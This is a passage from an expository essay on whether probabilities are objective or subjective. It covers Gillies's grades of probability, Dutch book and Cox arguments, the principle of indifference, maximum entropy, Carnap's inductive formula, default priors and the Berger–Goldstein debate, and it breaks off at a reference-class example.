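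He makes a partial exception for what he calls "pseudo-objective" probabilities. These apply to roulette wheels, shuffled cards, dice, lottery balls, large collections of gas molecules and the inheritance of genes, which are all so complex that they produce stable frequencies even if every step is determined. He leaves subatomic events out of his argument because physics seems to give them fixed probabilities. He treats probabilities in weather, sport and economics as judgements, though he allows that some judgements have better support than others. He would be more confident of 50% for a coin he had examined and then watched bounce off a hard surface than for one that a shady stranger had tossed half-heartedly.

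The philosopher Donald Gillies distinguished four grades of probability in *Philosophical Theories of Probability* (2000). *Fully objective* probabilities, such as those of radioactive decay, exist in the material world whatever people do. *Artefactual* probabilities also exist in the material world, but only because of something people do, such as making and throwing dice. An *intersubjective* probability belongs to a group whose members have exchanged information and agreed, and a *subjective* one belongs to a single person.

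Gillies's four grades subdivide two kinds of probability rather than measure different amounts of one quantity. Vervoort quotes a later definition in which Gillies says that objective interpretations take probability to have "nothing to do with human knowledge or belief". By that standard, fully objective and artefactual probabilities fall on the objective side of the sharp division, and the other two grades do not.

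Even a probability of the highest grade may require judgement when somebody has to put a number on it. D'Agostini (1995), in *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics*, considers the probability that a nitrogen molecule at room temperature is moving at between 400 and 500 metres per second. A textbook formula gives the answer. But an experimenter with a real vessel of nitrogen and a detector might have to say how probable it is that the first molecule to hit the detector will be moving at such a speed. An experienced physicist would check the equipment first, would probably offer a range instead of a single number, and might revise it after ten measurements. "Probability is objective as long as I am not asked to evaluate it," D'Agostini writes. Likewise, the figure of 0.0004 is right for a particular atom only if that atom is radium of the usual kind.

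Caticha's spectrum largely describes how a single probability changes as evidence comes in. New evidence can reduce agreement, as D'Agostini's account of the gravitational constant shows. In 1994, a physicist could look up the constant and give a 95% probability that it lay between 6.6709 and 6.6743, in the usual units. Three laboratories then reported values of 6.7154, 6.6656 and 6.6685. All three were outside that range, and they differed from one another by far more than their stated errors. By 1995, physicists had more evidence but agreed less, so their probability for the old range had become more objective if that means taking account of more evidence, and less objective if it means being shared among competent judges.

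The four everyday claims come out as follows:

| Claim | Freedom left by a theory that ties credence to known chances and frequencies | Type of probability | Effect of further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radium atom will decay within a year | None, for someone who knows the decay rate | Outside Spiegelhalter's argument; fully objective for Gillies | Measurements refine the rate, but the probability stays near 0.0004 |
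| The die will land six | None, for someone who knows that the die is fair | Pseudo-objective for Spiegelhalter; artefactual for Gillies | Earlier throws may reveal a bias |
| It will rain tomorrow | Some, within limits set by records of similar days | A judgement for Spiegelhalter; intersubjective for Gillies if forecasters have conferred and agreed | The probability moves towards 0 or 1 as the day approaches |
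| The opposition will win | A good deal | A judgement for Spiegelhalter; subjective or intersubjective for Gillies | The probability moves to 0 or 1 as officials count the votes |

The atom and the die come first in the two middle columns, and the election comes last or ties for last with the rain. The last column gives almost the reverse order. Physicists can learn nothing about a radium atom before it decays that would move the probability that it will decay far from 0.0004, whereas evidence can make the election result certain. Once officials have counted nearly all the votes, the probability that the opposition has won may depend less on anyone's judgement than does the probability that a real, slightly uneven die will land six. So calling one probability more objective than another means little without saying which scale is meant.

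### Replacing the scale with several qualities

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Christian Hennig (2017) would rather stop using the words "subjective" and "objective". In *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, they object that people use "objective" to describe a method and praise it at the same time. A method with no settings to adjust is objective in the sense that the researcher makes no choice, but it may suit the problem badly, and then the researcher must decide whether to believe the results. Fear of seeming subjective also leads researchers to hide their choices or ignore useful information.

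They propose seven virtues instead. The first four take over from "objectivity", the next two from "subjectivity", and the last belongs to both:

- **Transparency:** defining concepts clearly, planning openly and stating all assumptions, including those that nobody can check.
- **Consensus:** taking existing knowledge into account, following accepted rules where they are reasonable, and giving reasons that others could accept.
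- **Impartiality:** considering rival theories, looking for sources of bias and welcoming criticism.
- **Correspondence to observable reality:** connecting models to observations and saying what would count against them.
- **Awareness of multiple perspectives:** recognising that people bring different information and different aims.
- **Awareness of context dependence:** recognising that an analysis depends on its purpose, and being honest about one's own position.
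- **Investigation of stability:** checking whether the conclusions survive other assumptions and new data.

An analysis can have all of these qualities at once, so a researcher does not have to choose between being objective and being subjective. An election forecaster, for example, can model either who wins or the margin of victory. Gelman and Hennig point out that modelling who wins is easier to explain but usually throws information away. Choosing between the two requires judgement, and the forecaster can explain the choice, try the alternative and report whether the answer changes.

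The virtues can conflict, as Gelman and Hennig admit in the case of consensus and multiple perspectives, and this is a problem for a single scale. Suppose a company uses a secret method to make rain forecasts that fit the weather very well, while a public service explains every step but forecasts slightly worse. The company does better on correspondence to reality and the service on transparency. To say which forecast is more objective overall, we would have to make a further judgement about how much each virtue counts.

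The philosopher Jan Sprenger (2017) welcomes the proposal in *Comment on “Beyond Subjective and Objective in Statistics”*. He argues that when researchers are open about their subjective assumptions, others can criticise those assumptions more easily, which helps science move towards balanced judgements. He also asks for more detail on impartiality, which might mean putting evidence before values or weighing values against each other.

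Sprenger also argued that a statistician's prior expresses the belief the statistician *would* have if the model were true, not an actual degree of belief, and most models are probably false. This explains why the 99% that Anna and Ben reached for the third die was a sound conclusion assuming the die was one of two kinds, but not a sensible credence about the die itself. A probability can therefore be almost independent of anyone's prior and still depend heavily on the choice of model.

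In the collection by Celeux and colleagues, the statistician Christian Robert agreed that statisticians should move beyond the distinction, but doubted that new terms would make the subjective side of statistics any clearer to ordinary users. He did not regard consensus as a necessary virtue, and wanted to add the virtues of spelling out assumptions about data collection that nobody can check and being aware of how one has set any adjustable numbers in a method. He also thought the proposal too idealistic, since most users of statistics are unaware of their own choices or see no need to defend them, and almost anyone can produce an estimate without ever being proven wrong. This last objection concerns the proposal's chances of success and does not address the argument that objectivity is several things.

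### Uncertainty with two dimensions

The psychologists Craig Fox and Gülden Ülkümen suggest that people think about uncertainty along two dimensions. An event seems *epistemically* uncertain if someone could in principle know its outcome, and *aleatory* if it seems to depend on chance. Most events seem to be a mixture of both.

Ülkümen, Fox and Bertram Malle looked for this distinction in ordinary language in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (2016). In a two-year sample of *New York Times* articles, writers tended to use phrases like "I am 90% sure" for matters that someone could know and phrases like "I think there is a 90% chance" for matters of chance. Participants in experiments made similar choices when asked which phrase sounded more natural. When the researchers used both kinds of phrase for the same events, listeners thought that a speaker who was "sure" was relying on a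 feeling of knowing, and that one who spoke of a "chance" was relying on how often such things happen.

The distinction also affects the probabilities people give. *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* (David Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen, 2017) reports an experiment that asked people about pairs of teams in a basketball tournament. The official rankings gave everyone much the same idea of which team was stronger, but participants who regarded the results as more knowable gave probabilities closer to 0 or 1. In another experiment, the researchers changed only how randomly they selected the events, and people gave less extreme probabilities when the selection was more random.

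A single scale cannot represent this pattern. Clara's credence in heads is 1/2 both before and after the toss, but her uncertainty changes from aleatory to epistemic. Spiegelhalter reports that when he tosses a coin, peeks at it and covers it, most people hesitate to give a probability, then grudgingly repeat "50–50". They seem to notice that they are now uncertain in a different way, even though they give the same probability.

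These experiments are evidence about how people think and talk, and people could be wrong about what probability is. They are also not strong evidence against Caticha, because the two dimensions concern the source of someone's uncertainty, while his spectrum concerns how far a probability depends on personal judgement. For example, covering the coin changes the source of the uncertainty but does not make the probability of 1/2 any more or less a matter of opinion.

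### Sumpter's argument that there is no distance to measure

A scale that runs from opinion to fact implies that a credence can be nearer to or further from an objective probability. Sumpter (2026), in *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling*, argues that this idea makes no sense. He draws on the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who rejected the picture of a conceptual scheme on one side and uninterpreted content on the other. Sumpter thinks people repeat the mistake when they picture beliefs on one side and a number supplied by the world on the other. In his view, de Finetti made it too, because he accepted this picture and only denied that there was an objective probability on the world's side.

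Sumpter's example is a football team that scores from about one shot in ten. If a fan has a credence of 0.12 that the next shot will be a goal, its distance from the objective probability depends on what the objective probability refers to. If it refers to the shot itself, it is 1 or 0, because the ball either goes in or it doesn't, and Sumpter regards this comparison as trivial. If it refers to the frequency among similar shots, it might be 0.1. But someone had to decide which shots were similar, so the fan is comparing one model with another. Unless someone picks a group of similar shots, there is no frequency to measure the distance from.

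Sumpter concludes that no gap separates beliefs from the world, because beliefs are already about shots and goals, whereas de Finetti would conclude that probability is subjective. Sumpter adds two requirements to coherence. *Charity* means that other people must be able to interpret someone's beliefs as mostly true, and *triangulation* means that what the beliefs are about depends on several people responding to the same things. When statisticians choose a prior, they already practise charity by consulting experts and triangulate by using frequencies from related cases.

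The argument works well against anyone who supposes that every credence has a hidden true value. But it omits the kind of chance Lewis cared about most, a physical chance that is neither the outcome nor a frequency in a group that someone has picked. Perhaps a shot at goal has no such chance, but that is harder to say of a radium atom, and Sumpter would need a separate argument to rule it out there. Comparing beliefs with outcomes is also less trivial than he suggests, because we could tell from a thousand shots whether the fan or a rival gave better probabilities. Sumpter says that we should prefer a mathematical model to a fan's beliefs where the model is better calibrated over many seasons. He can therefore rank beliefs without measuring their distance from an objective probability, and Caticha needs only such a ranking.

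### Whether there are degrees between belief and world

The main objection to the spectrum view, which came up earlier with Clara's coin, is that nothing is partly a state of mind and partly a fact about the world. Both people who believe in objective chances and people who reject them raise this objection. The physicists Carlton Caves, Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack treat even quantum probabilities as personal beliefs, and in *Subjective probability and quantum certainty* they draw a "category distinction" between probabilities and physical facts.

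People who hold this view say that we can establish that a ruler is between 29 and 31 centimetres long, but that nobody can establish that an event has a probability of about 0.3. The usual test is to repeat the trial many times and count how often the event occurs, but this gives a frequency, which is a fact about what happened. We may calculate from the theory that the frequency has a probability of 0.99 of falling between 0.29 and 0.31, and we can check whether it does, but the 0.99 is another probability and raises the same problem. They conclude that no amount of evidence turns a belief into a physical fact.

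In *What is ontic and what is epistemic in the Quantum Mechanics*, Caticha (2025) separates two distinctions that people often confuse. One is between what is real, such as a particle's position, and what belongs to someone's knowledge or belief. The other is between objective and subjective. He says that probabilities always belong to knowledge or belief, but that they can lie "anywhere in the spectrum from objective to subjective". He considers those in quantum theory fully objective, while others can be subjective because two people may have different priors or data.

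Clara's 0.9 is therefore more objective than her 1/2 because it takes account of more information about how the coin landed, not because it is closer to being a property of the coin. She can claim that people who use such glimpses sensibly will usually be better off than people who ignore them, but if the coin landed tails and the glimpse misled her, she would have done better to stay at 1/2.

Other writers on quantum theory have also combined belief with objectivity. In *Quantum Probabilities Are Objective Degrees of Epistemic Justification*, Berghofer (2024) starts from a position close to Caves, Fuchs and Schack's, but replaces personal belief with the degree to which a person has objective justification for expecting something. Howard Barnum argues in *Quantum Knowledge, Quantum Belief, Quantum Reality* (2010) that some descriptions of quantum systems are objective to a degree that it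 would be unreasonable to deny, although they are not objects in the world. Both could say that anyone with the right evidence about a radium atom ought to have a credence of 0.0004 that it will decay within a year, without treating 0.0004 as a physical property.

The reply meets the objection, but it places the whole spectrum within epistemic probability, so the spectrum no longer connects credence with physical chance. Lewis could have accepted such a spectrum and kept his sharp division between credence and chance, and so could an objective Bayesian who believes in chances. Anyone who wants something between the two kinds needs a different proposal, such as the philosopher Wayne Myrvold's hybrid probabilities, which combine physics with limits on reasonable belief.

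The remaining dispute is whether there are also physical probabilities. A believer in chance says that radium atoms had a probability of decaying before anyone knew about it, and that this probability explains why they decayed at a steady rate. Caticha holds that the laws of quantum mechanics are rules for processing information about nature. He can say that the decays followed a regular pattern before anyone studied them, but he cannot explain that pattern by saying the atoms had a probability of decaying.

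In 2012 he wrote that nobody can completely eliminate the subjective element in probabilities, but in 2025 he wrote that quantum probabilities are fully objective. These statements can both be true if the theory fixes the probability for an ideal case and someone must judge whether a real atom fits that case. This would also explain why D'Agostini's physicist hesitates over the vessel of nitrogen after accepting the textbook formula.

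The amount of information behind a credence does not always determine its place on the scale. The two weather forecasters who gave rain a 70% and a 55% chance had looked at the same charts. If one of those numbers is more objective, the difference must come from how the forecasters used the charts or what they believed before seeing them.

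## What can be settled before any data: coherence, symmetry and starting probabilities

The two forecasters who gave rain a 70% and a 55% chance may have started from different priors. If so, and if reason alone could determine the right prior, at least one of them started with the wrong one. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several rules for choosing a prior. The least disputed is *coherence*, which requires only that a person's credences follow the rules of probability.

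### Credences as betting prices

De Finetti defined credence through bets. Someone has a credence of 0.7 in rain if 70p is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays £1 if it rains and nothing otherwise.

Suppose Dan has a credence of 0.3 in a home win in a football match, 0.3 in an away win, and 0.5 in there being a winner. The two sides cannot both win, so his credence in there being a winner should be 0.6. Eve, who may know nothing about football, sells him two bets for 30p each, one paying £1 for a home win and the other £1 for an away win. She then pays him 50p for a bet that pays her £1 if either side wins.

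| Result | Bet on a home win | Bet on an away win | Bet on a winner, which Dan sold | Dan's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | +70p | −30p | −50p | −10p |
| Away win | −30p | +70p | −50p | −10p |
| Draw | −30p | −30p | +50p | −10p |

Dan considers every price fair, but he loses 10p whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey observed in 1926 that anyone whose credences break the rules of probability is open to one. John Kemeny proved in 1955 that nobody can make a Dutch book against credences that obey the rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the argument for obeying the rules needs both results, because the threat of a Dutch book would be no reason to obey them if people who did so faced it too. Ramsey thought the underlying fault was inconsistency. Dan, for example, values the same prospect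 at 60p as two bets but at 50p as one.

The argument assumes that Dan has one fair price for each bet and would take either side at that price. Many people would pay 20p for a bet but refuse to sell it for less than 40p, and Eve might find no way to trap them. It also assumes that bets which are fair separately are fair together, that an extra pound is worth the same to Dan however many he has, and that betting doesn't affect the outcome or the value of the prize. Someone who bets heavily on sleeping well may lie awake worrying. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, when the money would have been useless to him.

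Ramsey avoided some of these problems by working from preferences instead of money. He started with a proposition that a person doesn't care about and would bet on or against equally happily. Their credence in it must be 1/2. He could then use gambles on that proposition to measure how much the person values other things. Suppose they value three holidays at 0, 60 and 100. If they are indifferent between the middle holiday for certain and a gamble that gives them the best one if it rains and the worst one if it doesn't, their credence in rain is (60 − 0) / (100 − 0), or 0.6. Ramsey showed that credences measured in this way obey the rules of probability, as long as the person's preferences are consistent in certain ways. Critics reply that one could also represent the same preferences with numbers that break those rules. Another argument for coherence is based on accuracy and doesn't rely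 on bets or preferences.

The American physicist Richard Cox derived the rules in 1946 without mentioning bets. He assumed that a single number can express how plausible a statement is, given some information. He also assumed that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A, which we can call x, and the plausibility of B once we accept A, which we can call y. Some function F(x, y) then gives the plausibility of both. Since we can group three statements joined by "and" in two ways without changing their meaning, F must satisfy

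F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

If F is continuous and always increases with x and y, we can rescale the plausibilities so that F is multiplication. This gives the rule P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Cox also assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and a similar argument shows that the two, suitably rescaled, add up to 1.

Someone whose opinions are too vague to express as a single number can reject Cox's first assumption. The derivation also needs a large supply of statements with different plausibilities. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed in 1999 that, for a finite set of statements, plausibilities can meet Cox's main conditions even when no rescaling turns them into probabilities.

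Even if these arguments succeed, they rule out very little. Dan can become coherent by raising his credence in a winner to 0.6, by lowering his credences in the home and away wins to 0.25 each, or by changing them to 0.49 and 0.01. Williamson notes that a strict subjectivist must even accept someone who gives heads a probability of 0 while knowing that the coin is symmetrical and has landed heads about half the time. Coherence is like consistency among ordinary beliefs, which can be consistent even if they are all false.

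### Symmetry and the cube factory

Laplace chose starting probabilities by counting equally possible cases. The idea behind this is that possibilities get equal probability when nothing we know favours one of them. Keynes, who was critical of the idea, named it the *principle of indifference* in 1921. If a prize is behind one of three doors and we know nothing else, each door gets a probability of 1/3.

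The principle of indifference needs a list of possibilities, and different lists can give different answers. Joseph Bertrand published puzzles of this kind in 1889, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts a later one from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot. What is the probability that a cube's sides are at most half a foot long?

- Sides range from 0 to 1 foot. If we spread probability evenly over them, the answer is 1/2.
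- Faces range from 0 to 1 square foot, and a half-foot cube has a face of 1/4 square foot. If we spread probability evenly over area, the answer is 1/4.
- Volumes range from 0 to 1 cubic foot, and a half-foot cube has a volume of 1/8 cubic foot. If we spread probability evenly over volume, the answer is 1/8.

All three calculations concern the same cubes. We could get any answer between 0 and 1 by using other powers of the side. Each answer is coherent by itself, and ignorance about the factory gives us no reason to prefer any of them.

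Someone who believes in a spectrum could say that the 1/3 for each door is more objective than any of the answers for the cube, because there is only one natural way to list the doors. That seems right, but it relies on a judgement about which lists are natural, and physics shows that such judgements can be wrong. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states. If we count the particles as separate individuals, there are four arrangements, and the particles share a state in two of them, so the probability that they share a state is 1/2. If we count only how many particles are in each state, there are three arrangements, and the probability is 2/3. If particles can never share a state, the probability is 0. Photons follow the second way of counting and electrons the third, which physicists could not have discovered from symmetry alone.

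Jaynes tried to rescue the principle by requiring people to give the same probabilities in any two problems about which they have the same knowledge. Suppose we know so little about the sizes of the cubes that changing the unit of length would leave our problem the same. Jaynes's condition then gives equal probability to equal *ratios*, so a side between 1/4 and 1/2 foot is as probable as one between 1/2 and 1 foot. If the smallest cube has a side of 1/8 foot, the range covers three doublings. Two of them are at or below half a foot, so the probability that the side is at most half a foot is 2/3. We also get 2/3 from areas and volumes, because each doubling of the side multiplies the area by four and the volume by eight.

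But the original puzzle has no smallest cube. As we lower the minimum size, the answer gets closer to 1, and without a minimum there are infinitely many doublings, which cannot all have the same positive probability. Statisticians call a prior *improper* if its total is infinite. According to *The Bayesian Way* (2025), such priors can still be useful, but one has to check that the posterior has a finite total. Before any data, this prior gives no usable answer. We also had to decide that the unit didn't matter, even though the puzzle mentions a limit of 1 foot.

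### Maximum entropy

In 1957 Jaynes proposed a rule for cases where we know something, but not enough to determine the probabilities. It uses *entropy*, which measures how evenly probability is spread:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ).

Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally probable. Jaynes's rule is to pick the set of probabilities with the highest entropy among those that fit what we know. If we know only a finite list of possible outcomes, this rule gives them equal probabilities, as the principle of indifference does.

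Jaynes's best-known example is a die that averages 4.5 over many throws, instead of the 3.5 expected from a fair die. Many sets of probabilities have that average. The one with the highest entropy makes each number about 1.45 times as probable as the number before it. The loaded die from Anna's drawer, which lands six half the time, also averages 4.5 if the other five numbers are equally probable.

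| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair die | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 3.5 | 1.79 |
| Maximum entropy | 5.4% | 7.9% | 11.4% | 16.5% | 24.0% | 34.7% | 4.5 | 1.61 |
| Loaded die from the drawer | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 4.5 | 1.50 |

Someone who knew only the average of the loaded die would therefore give a six a probability of about 35%, when its true frequency is 50%. If they also learned that the faces from one to five come up equally often, the same rule would give exactly 50%, so the answer depends on which facts are used as constraints.

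Choosing constraints takes judgement, as Caticha (2012) explains in *Entropic Inference*. He distinguishes cases by whether we know that a quantity is relevant and whether we know its expected value. Physicists know that expected energy is the relevant quantity for a gas in thermal equilibrium, so they can use it as a constraint even before they know its value. But if we know an average without knowing whether it is relevant, we have no guarantee of good predictions. Caticha also warns against treating the average of a small sample as an expected value. Two throws of a die that land three and six average 4.5, but they don't justify giving another six a probability of 35%. We could instead use the averages of the throws' squares and cubes as constraints.

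The rule also needs a starting distribution, or *underlying measure*. In the general version that Caticha uses, one maximises

S = −(p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + … + pₙ log(pₙ/qₙ)),

where the q's are the probabilities before the new information. If there is no new information, the answer is simply the q's. For the die, it seems natural to start with six equal q's. For the cubes, someone who starts with an even spread over sides gets 1/2, and someone who starts with an even spread over volumes gets 1/8, so maximum entropy doesn't solve the puzzle.

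Williamson's objective Bayesianism uses maximum entropy only within the limits that the evidence sets. In an example he borrows from Jakob Bernoulli, three ships leave port and one sinks. Counting ships gives each a 1/3 probability of having sunk, but someone who remembers that one ship was rotten, badly rigged and under an inexperienced captain should think that ship probably sank.

When reports conflict, Williamson allows any credence from the lowest report to the highest, and then chooses the most even one. Suppose that a penny looks symmetrical, has landed heads 47 times in 100, and comes from a mint that estimates a frequency of 0.45. His rule allows credences from 0.45 to 0.5 and selects 0.5, so the record of tosses and the mint's estimate have no effect on the result here.

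Williamson admits that evidence cannot justify choosing one credence over others that fit it equally well, and that without some other reason the choice would be a convention, like driving on the left. His main reason for splitting credence equally is caution. If a patient's symptoms fit both meningitis and flu, a doctor who gave meningitis a probability of 0 might fail to treat it. This is a good argument against 0, but a doctor who gave meningitis 0.3 would not ignore it either, so caution does not single out 0.5.

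The choice of language also affects the result. Someone whose only word for a book's appearance is "colourful" gives probability 1/2 to its not being colourful. Someone who has the words "red", "blue" and "green" instead gives probability 1/8 to its being none of them. If "colourful" means having at least one of those colours, these are the same possibility. A person who starts with "colourful" and then learns the other words can keep the original 1/2 by adding the definition as a constraint, but two people who start with different languages will still disagree. Williamson replies that a language contains knowledge about the world, because people develop words for distinctions that matter. If so, the two people didn't have the same information, but it is hard to say how much information a vocabulary contains.

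### Keynes, Ramsey and Carnap's free parameter

Keynes held that evidence supports a hypothesis to a definite degree as a matter of logic, not convention. He thought that we can't always express this degree as a number, but that people can sometimes perceive the relation directly. Ramsey replied that he couldn't perceive any such relations, and he suspected others couldn't either, because they disagreed so much about them. He added that nobody claimed to be sure of the relation even between statements as simple as "this is red" and "that is red". After Ramsey's death, Keynes partly conceded the point.

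Carnap later tried to calculate the logical probabilities that Ramsey said he could not perceive. Suppose that a bag holds three balls, each of which is either red or not, so that there are eight complete descriptions of the balls. If we give each description a probability of 1/8, the probability that the second ball is red is 1/2, and it stays at 1/2 after we see that the first is red. Someone with this prior would learn nothing about the unseen balls from the ones they had seen.

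Carnap preferred to spread probability evenly over the possible numbers of red balls rather than over the descriptions. Each number, from none to three, gets 1/4, which is then divided equally among the descriptions with that number. "All red" gets the full 1/4, while each of the three ways to have two red balls gets 1/12. The probability that the first two balls are both red is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, and the probability that the first is red is 1/2. So after we see that the first ball is red, the probability that the second is red rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

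He then found a whole family of rules that allow learning. If there are k kinds of outcome, and sⱼ of the s outcomes so far were of kind j, the probability that the next is of kind j is

(sⱼ + λ/k) / (s + λ).

The parameter λ (lambda) is a positive number that controls how cautiously one learns. Suppose a die has landed on six in five of ten throws. With λ = 6, the probability of a six on the next throw is (5 + 1)/(10 + 6), or 0.375. With λ = 60, it is (5 + 10)/(10 + 60), or about 0.21. The first probability has moved most of the way from 1/6 towards the observed frequency of 1/2, while the second has hardly moved. The difference would be slight after a thousand throws, but logic doesn't determine which λ is right after ten.

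So Ramsey's objection applies to λ as well. Another problem with Carnap's system is that in an infinite universe it gives a probability of 0 to any general law, however many instances people have observed. Its results also change when scientists adopt new concepts. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has defended the idea that evidence supports hypotheses to an objective degree, without claiming that the degree follows from logic. Detectives, for example, can sensibly ask how strongly their evidence points to a suspect even if nobody has a formula for the answer. But this view doesn't tell anyone which prior to use.

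### Default priors

Statisticians often use *default priors*, which are meant for general use and do not express anyone's beliefs. Berger, Bernardo and Sun, in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*, show how the cube problem arises in ordinary statistics. Suppose that a treatment works for 5 of 30 patients. A prior spread evenly over all success rates from 0 to 1 gives an estimated rate of 6/32, or 0.188. A prior spread evenly over the arcsine of the rate's square root, a common transformation, gives 5.5/31, or 0.177. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty of about 0.07 in either estimate, but it comes from an arbitrary choice of scale.

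In 1946 the British scientist Harold Jeffreys published a rule that removes this choice. It makes the prior for an unknown quantity θ proportional to √I(θ), where I(θ), the *Fisher information*, measures how well the planned experiment could distinguish θ from nearby values. In this example the rule gives 0.177 on either scale. But the prior depends on the experiment's design. If the doctors had planned to stop at the fifth success, and that had come with the thirtieth patient, the same results would give 5/30.5, or 0.164.

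Jeffreys's rule can go badly wrong when there are many unknowns. Berger and colleagues consider a table with about a thousand categories and only three observations, two in one category and one in another. The rule amounts to using Carnap's formula with λ equal to half the number of categories, or about 500. The two categories that contain all the data then get a combined probability of only 0.008, compared with about 0.75 if λ = 1. Berger and colleagues prefer *reference priors*, which maximise the information the data are expected to provide about the quantity of interest. They still conclude that "there is no unambiguous objectivity", and that a good default is a prior that the profession agrees to use.

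| Rule | What it determines | What people still have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | How credences must fit together | Almost every starting value |
| Indifference | Equal shares for the listed possibilities | The list, or the scale for a continuous quantity |
| Jaynes's invariance | Equal probabilities in equivalent problems | Which problems are equivalent |
| Maximum entropy | The most even spread that fits the constraints | The constraints and the underlying measure |
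| Carnap's formula | How a prediction changes with the observed counts | λ and the categories |
| Jeffreys's rule | The same prior on every scale | The statistical model and the experiment |

### Berger against Goldstein

In 2006 the journal *Bayesian Analysis* published a debate on how statisticians should choose priors. James Berger (2006) defended default priors in *The case for objective Bayesian analysis*, while Michael Goldstein (2006) argued in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis* that only a subjective approach is feasible for many important practical problems.

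Berger agreed that no analysis is entirely objective, and he thought no single method of learning from data could be both fully coherent and objective in every case. He defended objective methods largely on practical grounds. In a study of fuel economy with about 3,000 unknown quantities, his team asked engineers for their beliefs about some of them. The engineers knew statistics and had extensive training for the task, but at first they were so overconfident that the ranges different engineers gave almost never overlapped. Berger thought it better to use experts' limited time to build a good model.

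Berger also judged default priors by how often they lead to correct results. A psychiatrist had asked him for a simple way to calculate the probability that a patient with a positive test has the disease, when the frequency of the disease and the accuracy of the test are both uncertain. He suggested using Jeffreys's rule to set the prior for each unknown. In simulations with small samples, he checked how often the resulting 95% intervals missed the true value. Ideally, 2.5% of intervals would lie above the true value and 2.5% below it, and the actual rates were all between 2.2% and 2.9%. In one of the same tests, a standard non-Bayesian method missed on one side 0.04% of the time and on the other 4.4%.

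Default priors can conflict with coherence, however. Suppose that an instrument's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. Whatever the reading, almost every objective method gives a probability of 1/2 that the true value is below it. An opponent can exploit this by betting on "below" after every positive reading and "above" after every negative one. If the true value is one standard deviation above zero, the opponent wins on the half of readings that are above it and on the 16% that are negative. The advantage shrinks as the true value moves away from zero but never disappears. Berger concluded that coherence in betting is too strict a standard for reporting what data show. He added that subjective priors are not coherent in practice either, because experts can specify only a few features of their beliefs, and statisticians who fill in the rest by different methods get different priors.

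In his rejoinder, *Subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics* (2006), Goldstein described the advantages of Berger's approach as pragmatic, because they simplify the statistician's work. Berger's example, the fuel study, supports Goldstein to some extent, since the team had almost no data on some quantities and had to rely on the engineers for those. Goldstein had also developed a method that makes the experts' task easier, since they need to provide only averages, variances and how quantities vary together.

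Other statisticians disagreed about what was at issue. O'Hagan (2006), in *Science, subjectivity and software*, called objective Bayesian methods a "dangerous heresy", but admitted that he had chosen dramatic language on purpose. Wasserman (2006), in *Frequentist Bayes is Objective*, counted a Bayesian method as objective if it performs well in repeated use. Draper (2006), in *Coherence and calibration*, held that all Bayesian work is subjective and needs to be both coherent and well calibrated, and that default priors only sometimes help with calibration. The two sides were closer than the debate suggested. In his *Rejoinder* (2006), Berger warned that he was taking a more extreme position than he perhaps believed, and said that he disagreed with little in Goldstein's paper.

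### The dispute since then

Statisticians still have no general consensus on which default priors are right, or whether any are, according to the review *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025). *Properly constrained reference priors decay rates for efficient and robust posterior inference* (2024) concludes that no way of choosing a prior is at once objective, easy to compute and satisfactory in every other respect.

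The question in Carnap's three-ball example also comes up in recent work on choosing between models. Researchers often want to know which of many variables, such as genes, affect an outcome. One prior gives every combination of genes the same probability, like the prior under which observing some balls doesn't change the probabilities for the others. Jeffreys suggested a prior that gives every possible *number* of relevant genes the same probability, then divides it equally among the combinations of that size, as Carnap did.

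*On Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection* (Berger, García-Donato and Pericchi, 2026) compares these two priors with six others. For a million genes, the first prior gives a probability of about 95% that between 499,000 and 501,000 are relevant, which hardly any geneticist would believe. In a study of 4,088 genes, the first prior left most of them with a probability of around 1/2 of being relevant. From the same data, Jeffreys's prior gave one gene a probability of 0.97 and put 97% of the genes below 0.005. But in a study of childhood obesity, Jeffreys's prior made the model with all 47 candidate variables the most probable, which is implausible.

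Berger and colleagues had hoped to find one prior to recommend for general use, but they didn't find one. With 200 candidate variables, the starting probability of each variable ranges from 1% to 50% across the eight priors. The best choice depends on how strongly a researcher wants to favour small models, and on whether adding more candidates should make each one less likely to matter. It probably should if many of the candidates are irrelevant.

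Ritov (2025) argues in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* that in models with vast numbers of unknowns, subjective priors, which express a statistician's real beliefs, can fail badly for values of those unknowns that nobody could honestly ignore. Bayesian methods can still work, but only with priors designed to perform well in repeated use. Different questions about the same data may then need different priors, which could not all represent what one person believes.

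Other parts of an analysis may be more subjective than the prior. Berger wrote in 2006 that the choice of model usually affects the answer much more than the prior does. Fienberg (2006) argued in *Does it Make Sense to be an “Objective Bayesian”?* that the likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the data, is also subjective and hard to separate from the prior. In the blog post *Bayesian inference with informative priors is not inherently “subjective”*, Gelman writes that using background knowledge to set the prior for a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, is no more subjective than choosing logistic regression in the first place.

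## Choosing the reference class and the statistical model

Priors would matter less if people could read probabilities straight from records. A frequency in a fixed group of people is about as objective as a number can be, since anyone who counts correctly gets the same answer. But a person belongs to many groups with different death rates, which is the same problem that arose in von Mises's theory.

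Suppose an insurer has followed 10,000 men from age 65 to age 75. Fred is 65, smokes, and runs every morning, and the insurer wants a probability that he will live to 75.

| Group | Men | Alive at 75 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
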